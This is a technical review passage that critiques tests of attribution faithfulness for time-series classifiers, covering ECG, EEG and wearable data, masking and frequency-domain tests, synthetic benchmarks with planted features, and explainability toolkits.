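| Ranking | Delete top 3.125% (higher is better) | Delete top 25% | Keep only top 3.125% (lower is better) | Keep only top 25% |
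|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, Integrated Gradients | 66.39 | 133.56 | 37.98 | 20.08 |
| Time steps, Integrated Gradients | 10.13 | 50.86 | 94.58 | 57.27 |
| Frequencies, random | 8.53 | 37.03 | 123.71 | 100.39 |

The frequency scores clearly beat a random choice of frequencies. Comparing them with the time-step scores is less fair. A pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies, so deleting 3% of the frequencies can remove almost all of it, while deleting 3% of the time steps leaves the wave nearly complete. The gap shows that frequencies are a better unit for masking a pulse, but not that the time-step scores were wrong.

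Two controls are missing. The first is ranking the frequencies by strength alone, which might do nearly as well as Integrated Gradients because that method multiplies by the size of each component. The second is a random choice of time steps. Some changes are also large enough to suggest distribution shift. For a person with a pulse of 80, a change of 133 means an estimate of either 213 or below zero.

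In the EEG test, keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the seizure probability by an average of 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a randomly chosen source. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed it by 0.178, compared with 0.008 for a random one. The top source was nearly enough for the prediction, but most of the seizure probability remained without it. This is probably because the sources were redundant, since a second source in the main example also contained some seizure activity. Changing the domain can still leave the same evidence in more than one place.

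Kechris and colleagues also compared domains using Cumulative Prediction Difference, which adds up the output changes as values are masked one by one. On recordings of physical activity, with masked values replaced by averages, TIMING scored 0.463 on time steps. Their own method scored 0.207 on frequencies and 1.183 on the cepstrum, a transform based on the logarithm of the frequency components. They conclude that the best domain depends on the task. That may be true, but part of the difference may come from how much each step disturbs the signal, since masking one frequency alters every time step, while TIMING's masks alter one value at a time.

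### Disrupting a named cue and a matched control

Li and colleagues tested explanations given in words rather than scores. Their system describes the evidence for a beat's label, such as a wide QRS complex, a missing P wave or an irregular interval between beats. For 160 beats from the MIT-BIH test set, they disrupted the cue named in each explanation. As a control, they applied a matched disruption to an unrelated region.

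When the named cue was disrupted, the system labelled 3 of the 160 beats correctly, compared with 148 after the control disruption. The 3 correct labels were spread evenly across the kinds of cue, with one among the 53 beats explained by the QRS complex, one among the 54 explained by the P wave and one among the 53 explained by the intervals.

The strength of this design is its control, which lets the tester subtract the effect of masking itself. If masking the target lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.40, a drop of 0.55, and masking the control lowers it to 0.85, a drop of 0.10, the tester can attribute the difference of 0.45 to the evidence in the target. This assumes that both masks disturb the network equally, apart from the evidence they remove.

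An accuracy of under 2% is nevertheless suspicious. Guessing among the system's four classes would give 25% on average, so the disruptions did more than erase information. They may have created signs of another class. Widening a normal QRS complex, for instance, makes the beat look as if it started in the lower chambers, and would change the label whichever cues the explanation had named. In their account of the test, Li and colleagues do not specify how they disrupted the cues, or whether they altered the signal itself or the measurements and written analysis that the system derives from it. In the second case, the result would show that the system uses these measurements and analysis, but not that they describe the signal correctly.

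An unrelated region is also an easy control, and disrupting a different cue in the same beat would be a stricter test. If an explanation names the QRS complex, the tester should also disrupt the P wave. If the label changes just as often with either disruption, the test shows that the beat matters but not that the QRS complex in particular does. Testers could check attribution scores the same way, by disrupting a high-scoring wave and, as the control, a low-scoring wave in the same beat.

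### Rank correlations over five segments

EEG-Xplain tests attributions for foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled EEG before being adapted to a task. For the timing of evidence, Ma and Wang used recordings of periodic discharges, abnormal bursts that recur at fairly regular intervals across the whole brain. They cut each recording into 5, 9 or 15 segments, depending on the model, and averaged the attribution for each segment position over all the recordings. They then replaced one segment at a time with noise of the same mean and variance, and recorded the average fall in confidence. The result is the rank correlation between the attributions and the falls:

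ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of segments and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of segment i. Averaging over more recordings does not change n, which is 5, 9 or 15.

Five segments can be ordered in only 120 ways, so the chance of reaching a given correlation with a random ranking is easy to count:

| ρ for five segments | Orderings that reach at least this value | Two-sided probability |
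|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 120 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 120 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 8 of 120 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 14 of 120 | 0.233 |

With five segments, only a perfect correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With 15 segments, a correlation of about 0.52 is enough. Ma and Wang mark a correlation of −0.9 over five segments as significant at 5%, and one of 1.0 as significant at 0.1%, but the exact p-values are 0.083 and 0.017. A common approximation gives 0.037 for the correlation of −0.9, which would explain why they marked it as significant.

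Three of the five models had five segments, and each was tested with six attribution methods, giving 18 correlations. If every ranking were random, we would expect about 1.5 of these correlations (18 × 10/120) to reach 0.9 or −0.9, and two did. For one model, four methods all had a correlation of 0.8, which Ma and Wang consider moderate evidence that the attributions are reliable. But all four were compared with the same ranking of confidence falls, and they may have put the segments in the same order.

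Five of the six ρ values published for the model with nine segments also can't come from nine distinct ranks, which only allow multiples of 1/60. Three of the six values (0.771, 0.657 and 0.029) fit a calculation with six segments, and the other three (0.700, 0.636 and 0.536) fit one with eleven. This would also explain why Ma and Wang mark 0.636 as significant but not 0.771.

Occlusion over 15 segments had the highest correlation, 0.686, again helped by its similarity to the masking test. But on one of the five-segment models, its correlation was −0.7. Either the choice of replacement value reversed the ranking, or the five segments mattered about equally and their order was mostly noise. The second explanation fits periodic discharges well, because each segment may contain a similar burst. In that case, a low correlation would be weak evidence against the attribution. Ma and Wang also mention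 redundancy across segments as a possible cause of low correlations.

A better analysis would compute one correlation per recording and then average them. For random rankings of n = 5 segments, a single correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) = 0.5. The average over 100 recordings from different patients has a standard error of 0.05, so an average correlation as weak as 0.15 would be detectable. The per-recording analysis would also avoid averaging bursts that fall at different positions in different recordings.

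### Label flips after substituting a mean signal

Kuschel and colleagues tested whether a network could tell lying down from stepping in 14 people who wore a wristband. The wristband recorded heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The network classified 99% of the 30-second windows correctly.

Their explanations score whole components, such as the average heart rate or its variability, instead of time steps. Each component gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the method looks for the smallest weights that leave the output almost unchanged. It minimises

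mean(w) + 25 × max(0, |M(x_w) − M(x)| − 0.01)

where M is the network and x_w the signal rebuilt from the weighted components and the mean training signal. A component with a weight of zero is one the prediction can do without.

The test then replaces the most important components with the mean training signal and counts how many predicted labels flip. Replacing one component flipped 51.2% of the labels, replacing two flipped 52.0%, and replacing three flipped 50.2%. As with the FordA engine recordings, a rate near half suggests that the network gave every altered window the same label. If so, the test provides no evidence about the ranking beyond the first component. Separate flip rates for lying and stepping would show whether this happened.

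A second network in the study received summary values such as the minimum, mean and maximum heart rate. The study used SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values, to explain this network's predictions. Removing the most important feature flipped 27.9% of the labels, removing the top two flipped 29.5%, and removing the top three flipped 55.5%. On average, the top three features were the minimum, mean and maximum heart rate, so the flip rate probably jumped at three because any one of these values can substitute for the others. Treating the heart-rate level as one component avoids this redundancy.

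Kuschel and colleagues also removed every component that their method rated unimportant, and only 0.2% of the labels flipped. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the method already sets the weights so that the output hardly changes. The study also doesn't include a control that removes components at random.

### Walking, breathing and machines

Some of these tests transfer to other periodic signals better than others, and matched controls transfer well wherever the tester can find the same phase in another cycle. For a network that detects a limp from a motion sensor, the target could be the moment the injured leg touches the ground, and the control could be the same moment for the healthy leg. The tester would have to mask each of these in every step, because the evidence of the limp repeats.

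Deleting frequencies suits machines that run at constant speed, where a fault often has a fixed frequency. It works less well when the speed changes within a recording, as breathing does during exercise, because the rhythm then spreads over many frequencies. Segment correlations require segments defined by position in the cycle rather than by fixed times, such as fifteen phases of each step. Using a mean training signal also requires aligned cycles, and aligning them removes any evidence in the time between them.

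## Checking the tests against planted answers and against each other

When an attribution gets a low masking score on a real recording, it is unclear whether the attribution or the test is at fault. Synthetic signals with planted features can help. The tester trains a network on them, explains its predictions with several attribution methods, and scores each attribution both by how well it matches the planted position and by masking. If masking is a good proxy for this match, the attributions that best locate the planted feature should also get the best masking scores.

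### Seventy datasets from 2020

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. Each signal has 50 channels and 50 time steps of noise. The generating program makes some values informative, such as those in a box in the middle, by adding 1 to them for one class and subtracting 1 for the other. Ten layouts of the informative values and seven kinds of noise give 70 datasets.

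The researchers applied ten attribution methods to four architectures. They replaced masked values with new draws from the noise distribution, which they knew because they had created it. They then compared the fall in accuracy with precision (how much of what the attribution highlights is informative) and recall (how much of the informative part it highlights).

The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel at those steps. Masking and comparison with the planted positions also gave conflicting results. In most cases, the attributions that produced the steepest falls in accuracy when masked had the lowest precision and recall against the planted positions.

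Ismail and colleagues point out that a network may not need every informative value. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of n informative values is centred on +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A network that uses only these n values can therefore reach an accuracy of Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three values give 95.8%, and nine give 99.9%. If the box holds 100 informative values, a network that reaches 99.9% can ignore 91 of them. A faithful attribution for that network would have a recall of 9%, and masking the nine values it ranks highest would remove all the information the network uses for its prediction.

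This explains steep falls with low recall. It does not explain low precision, part of which may come from noise whose successive values are correlated. With such noise, values outside the box can act as suppressors, which help a network subtract the noise.

The replacement values were also less neutral than Ismail and colleagues suggest. Each value was plausible on its own, but every training signal contained a complete box, so the networks had never processed a half-erased box.

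### One planted window in 150 steps

Baer and colleagues used much simpler signals in their synthetic-data study of June 2025. Each has one channel of 150 time steps and is the sum of normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a feature in a window at a random position. With A for the amplitude, L for the window length and t for the step within the window, the four shapes are:

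| Shape | Value added at step t |
|---|---|
| Level shift | A |
| Pulse | A exp(−(t − L/2)² / 2σ²), with σ = L/6 |
| Sine wave | A sin(2πt/10) |
| Trend | At/(L − 1) |

Both classes contain the same shape. In four datasets, the classes differ in amplitude (1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1), and the window is 60 steps. In the other four, they differ in length (30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1), and the amplitude is 2.

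Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 signals from each dataset, then explained their predictions for 300 test signals per dataset with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Fifteen of the 16 networks had a test accuracy of at least 0.90, and InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude had 0.72.

Their localisation score is the AUPRC, adjusted for chance as Gumpfer and colleagues adjusted coverage. The chance level is the share of the signal inside the window, either 0.2 or 0.4. For a 60-step window it is 0.4, so an AUPRC of 0.7 becomes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. For masking, they used the degradation score and replaced the masked steps with zero or noise. They masked one step at a time and stopped once they had masked as many steps as the window contained.

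Localisation scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but degradation scores were higher for class 0 in six of the eight. For sine waves of different amplitude, for example, localisation scores averaged 0.53 for class 1 and 0.22 for class 0.

Baer and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the two scores for each signal and averaged it by dataset and class. The averages ranged from −0.18 (class 0, sine waves of different amplitude) to 0.291 (class 1, sine waves of different length).

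Someone choosing an attribution method needs to know whether the same method scores best on both measures. In the published averages, with zero as the replacement, the method with the best localisation score also had the best degradation score in 14 of the 32 combinations of dataset, network and class. Picking one of the three methods at random would give about 11 matches.

### A reversal that depends on the network

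Averaging over the two networks hides a large difference between them. The table gives the mean degradation score over the three attribution methods and both replacements, for the six datasets without level shifts.

| Dataset | ResNet, class 0 | ResNet, class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 | InceptionTime, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, amplitude | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Sine, amplitude | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
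| Trend, amplitude | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Pulse, length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Sine, length | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Trend, length | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

On ResNet, class 0 has the higher score in all six datasets, while class 1 stays close to zero. On InceptionTime, class 1 has the higher score in four of the six. Localisation scores are higher for class 1 on both networks in all six datasets. The two measures therefore rank the classes in opposite orders on ResNet but mostly agree on InceptionTime.

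### Is masking or the planted window at fault?

Baer and colleagues conclude that masking does not reliably show whether an attribution has found the feature that distinguishes the classes. One interpretation, which the ResNet results support, is that masking is a poor proxy. On sine waves of different amplitude, occlusion located the window much better for class 1 than for class 0 (0.681 against 0.308), but its degradation score with zero as the replacement was much lower for class 1 (0.231 against 0.561). For the masking results to be correct, all three attribution methods would have to fail on class 1. It seems more likely that ResNet's class 1 output responds to masking in a way that has little to do with the attributions, as happened with some classes in real datasets.

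The other interpretation is that the planted window is a poor standard for what the network used. Baer and colleagues note that a network may detect a level shift from the points where the level changes. Judging by the formulas, the problem seems to extend to other shapes. A pulse in a 60-step window has a σ of 10 steps, so it is below 14% of its peak in the outer 20 steps (10 at each end). With an amplitude of 2, the pulse is below 0.28 there, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The localisation score counts those steps as fully relevant, although a network gains almost nothing from them.

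In the length datasets, the feature has the same amplitude in both classes but is shorter in class 0. A network therefore recognises class 0 partly by the feature's absence from the time steps where the longer version would continue. Those steps are outside the class 0 window, so a faithful attribution might mark them and score lower as a result. This could explain part of the lower localisation scores for class 0, though not in the amplitude datasets, where both windows have the same length.

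Each interpretation is probably right for some datasets. Telling them apart requires a third measurement that shows what the network used without relying on the whole window or on a replacement value.

Synthetic data makes this possible because the tester has the noise and the feature separately. In the amplitude datasets, the tester can take a class 1 signal, keep its noise and reduce the sine wave from amplitude 2 to 1. The result is an ordinary class 0 signal, so distribution shift cannot explain a change in the output. The tester then changes the amplitude in only ten time steps at a time and records how much each change moves the output. The training data should also include partly changed signals, labelled by the amplitude that covers more of the window, so that these signals are not out of distribution either.

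These changes give a reference map of what the network depends on. The tester can score this map on both tests as if it were an attribution, alongside the full window and random scores. If the reference map does best on the masking test but has a low localisation score, the planted window was the wrong standard. If maps that don't match it do better on the masking test, the masking test is faulty. The tester should also change several segments together, because changing one at a time would miss evidence that repeats within the window. Neither study included this experiment.

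### Checking that the network relies on the feature

Each of these studies used its own program to generate signals. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a shared Python package for this task. The user chooses a background for each class, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and adds a feature at a fixed or random position. The package records the feature's position in every signal. In signals with several channels, each channel can have its own feature, and the user can align the features' time windows across channels.

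The package then compares attributions with the recorded positions using eight measures, including the AUPRC, the pointing game and the share of the attribution inside the window. Two others, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error, can mislead because they compare the attribution with a map of ones inside the window and zeros outside. If the window covers 20% of the signal, an attribution of zero everywhere has a mean absolute error of 0.20. An attribution of 0.1 inside the window and 0 outside ranks every step correctly, but its error is only slightly lower, at 0.18.

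The package has no built-in check that a network relies on the planted feature. Baer describes the usual assumption that an accurate network probably uses the feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes. He warns that this assumption fails if the generating process leaves other differences between the classes, such as in overall signal statistics.

Standardisation can create such a difference. Baer and colleagues standardised their signals before training. Suppose they rescaled each signal separately to a standard deviation of 1. A sine wave of amplitude A that covers 40% of the signal raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 0.4 × A²/2, which is 1.2 for class 0 (A = 1) and 1.8 for class 1 (A = 2). After rescaling, the noise outside the window has a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A classifier could then identify the class about nine times out of ten from the 90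 steps outside the window alone, so high accuracy would be weak evidence that a network used the window. A tester can check for this by deleting the window and training a second network on the rest.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure how much the trained model relies on each component instead of assuming it. They define a component's correct importance as the fall in the model's output when they remove it, as in occlusion. If the model ignores a component, its correct importance is zero, even if the data were designed to make it matter.

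The signals come from computer-generated birds built from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Each signal records the distance from a bird's centre to each point around its outline, in a series of up to 1,251 steps. Removing a wing means deleting it from the picture and tracing the outline again. The original bird dataset also includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so that such birds are not new to a model.

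The classifier, which combines many random filters with a linear model, had to distinguish 47 kinds of bird and had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this score does not matter, because the reference describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. They compared five attribution methods with the reference. The similarity score measures the overlap between two maps and equals 1 for a perfect match. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

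| Attribution method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelShap | 0.007 | 0.500 |

RISE masks random stretches of the signal and records how the output changes, while T-SHAP estimates Shapley values for stretches of the series. RISE's lead calls for the same caution as occlusion's lead in masking tests, because RISE computes its scores in much the same way as the researchers computed the reference. KernelShap's similarity may be partly due to how few steps it scored. If the reference were spread evenly over all 1,251 steps, a map with all its weight on nine of them would have a similarity of 9/1,251, or about 0.007.

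The reference has weaknesses too. Removing a wing shortens the outline, so every later point moves to an earlier time step. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed to align the two series, which keeps the distances comparable but leaves the positions misaligned, so some of the change in output may come from the shift. Like occlusion, the reference also gives no importance to parts that can substitute for each other.

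Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used their reference to rank attribution methods, not to check masking tests. Someone could check those tests with the same data by computing masking scores for these attributions and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the reference.

### Three criteria with three winners

A planted answer doesn't help when two faithfulness tests disagree because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their four-input model, introduced earlier, shows this for three criteria. The model outputs 20 when all inputs are on. Attribution A is (12, 3, 2, 1), B is (2, 1, 4, 3), and C is (2, 4, 3, 1).

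| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Fall after masking the top two (high is good) | Fall after keeping only the top two (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| B | 28 | 19 | 14 |
| C | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |

Each attribution does best on one test, and C does best on its test because its top two inputs are the pair that best preserves the output when the others are masked. A degradation score with one masking step of two inputs would be the output after masking the bottom two minus the output after masking the top two. This gives 6 − 1 = 5 for B, 7 − 5 = 2 for C and 1 − 6 = −5 for A. On a real network, many testers would take A's negative score to mean that its ranking is backwards, although its scores for single inputs are exactly right.

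To compare such criteria, Shanklin and colleagues divide each one into three parts:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the tester gives the model
- the assessment, a rule for how well the model's response to one altered input fits the explanation
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one score, usually by averaging

For infidelity, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and observed change in output. For masking, it is the observed change.

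They set four conditions for describing a criterion in this form:

1. The tester chooses the comparisons from the input, the explanation and reference information fixed in advance, without further use of the model's outputs.
2. The assessment uses the model only through its outputs for the original and the altered input, and depends on at least one of them.
3. The score depends only on the assessments, and improving a single-number assessment never lowers it.
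4. The explanation affects the comparisons, the assessment or both.

A test that fails one of these conditions falls outside the framework, but it is not necessarily a bad test. Retraining tests such as ROAR fall outside because they change the model. Localisation scores fail the second condition because they use no model output. The conflict in Baer and colleagues' data is therefore between a faithfulness criterion and a comparison with the data recipe. Cumulative Prediction Difference also fails the second condition, because it compares each masked signal with the next instead of with the original. Serramazza and colleagues broke the first condition by dropping replacement values on which attributions did poorly.

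Shanklin and colleagues fit eight published criteria into this form. Two test whether the attribution scores predict changes in the output, three test whether altering the top inputs changes it, and three test whether the top inputs are enough to produce it or the remaining ones can change without affecting it. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreements. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may apply the same idea to different claims, or their tests may measure the same quantity imperfectly.

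They support the second reason. All eight criteria use the model's outputs to score an explanation, but it is unclear whether an attribution is meant to predict those outputs or to pick out a few important inputs. If this is right, averaging the criteria won't give a more accurate answer, because the criteria don't all estimate the same quantity and their errors therefore won't cancel.

The argument is persuasive for the four-input model, where every number is exact and so measurement error is impossible, but it is weaker as a general account of the literature. All eight criteria use model outputs as the standard, partly because the second condition excludes any criterion that doesn't. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the network's internal computation would call this a disagreement about the concept itself.

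Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether choices such as the replacement value change the claim being tested or only add error. This is a central problem for signals. On the Wafer data, occlusion ranked first when the replacement was the local mean and last when it was Gaussian noise. Most users want to know what a network does without the evidence rather than how it responds to noise in particular, so most of that difference is better treated as measurement error, and using several replacements still makes sense.

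They advise stating what the explanation is supposed to claim and justifying the criterion by its use. They try this on letters that tell people in the United States why a lender refused them credit. One published procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter.

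The letter should show the applicant where the application fell short, which is a reason to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold. This purpose does not determine whether to divide joint effects as Shapley values do. Knowing what an explanation is for can therefore narrow the choice of criterion without leaving only one.

### Which tests the software offers

In practice, many researchers use whichever tests their software provides. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found six toolkits that claim to support time series. TSInterpret, tsCaptum and SIGN-XAI-2 produce attributions but offer no tests. The other three contain 52 different metrics between them:

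| Toolkit | Number of metrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 36 | masking in order of importance, stability, weight randomisation, pointing game |
| time_interpret | 17 | output after masking or keeping the top values, precision and recall curves |
| XTSC-Bench | 11, all taken from Quantus | stability, correlation between scores and output changes, pointing game |

Six of the 52 metrics work only on images, and all six are in Quantus: infidelity, continuity, selectivity, Focus, and two masking tests called IROF and ROAD. The formula for infidelity does not require an image, and Mercier and colleagues computed it for time series, so the restriction presumably comes from the code. Another 44 accept time series but were not designed for them. Only two, mask information and mask entropy, come from work on time series. Peter and colleagues describe both as comparisons with a known mask,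 so they cannot be used on most real recordings. The list includes neither the degradation score nor Cumulative Prediction Difference, and none of its metrics evaluates attributions over frequencies.

Quantus and time_interpret also use the name "sufficiency" for two different metrics, which come from different papers. The only metric that both toolkits implement is the area under the ROC curve, and their results for it matched. Users have no second implementation to check the other metrics against.

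The same attribution method can also give different results in different toolkits. Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect right bundle branch block in PTB-XL recordings and ran Integrated Gradients in TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, both with a zero baseline and 50 steps. Over 443 test recordings, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of maps was −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. The top 5% of values had an intersection over union of 0.26, about ten times what chance would give but low for what should be the same calculation. Four other methods gave identical results in both toolkits.

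In the example shown, only the SIGN-XAI-2 map marks the M-shaped wave that cardiologists associate with the condition. This makes the map more plausible, but it does not show that its scores were calculated correctly. Completeness is a better check here. Anyone with the two maps can add up each map's scores and see which total equals the change in output from the baseline to the recording.
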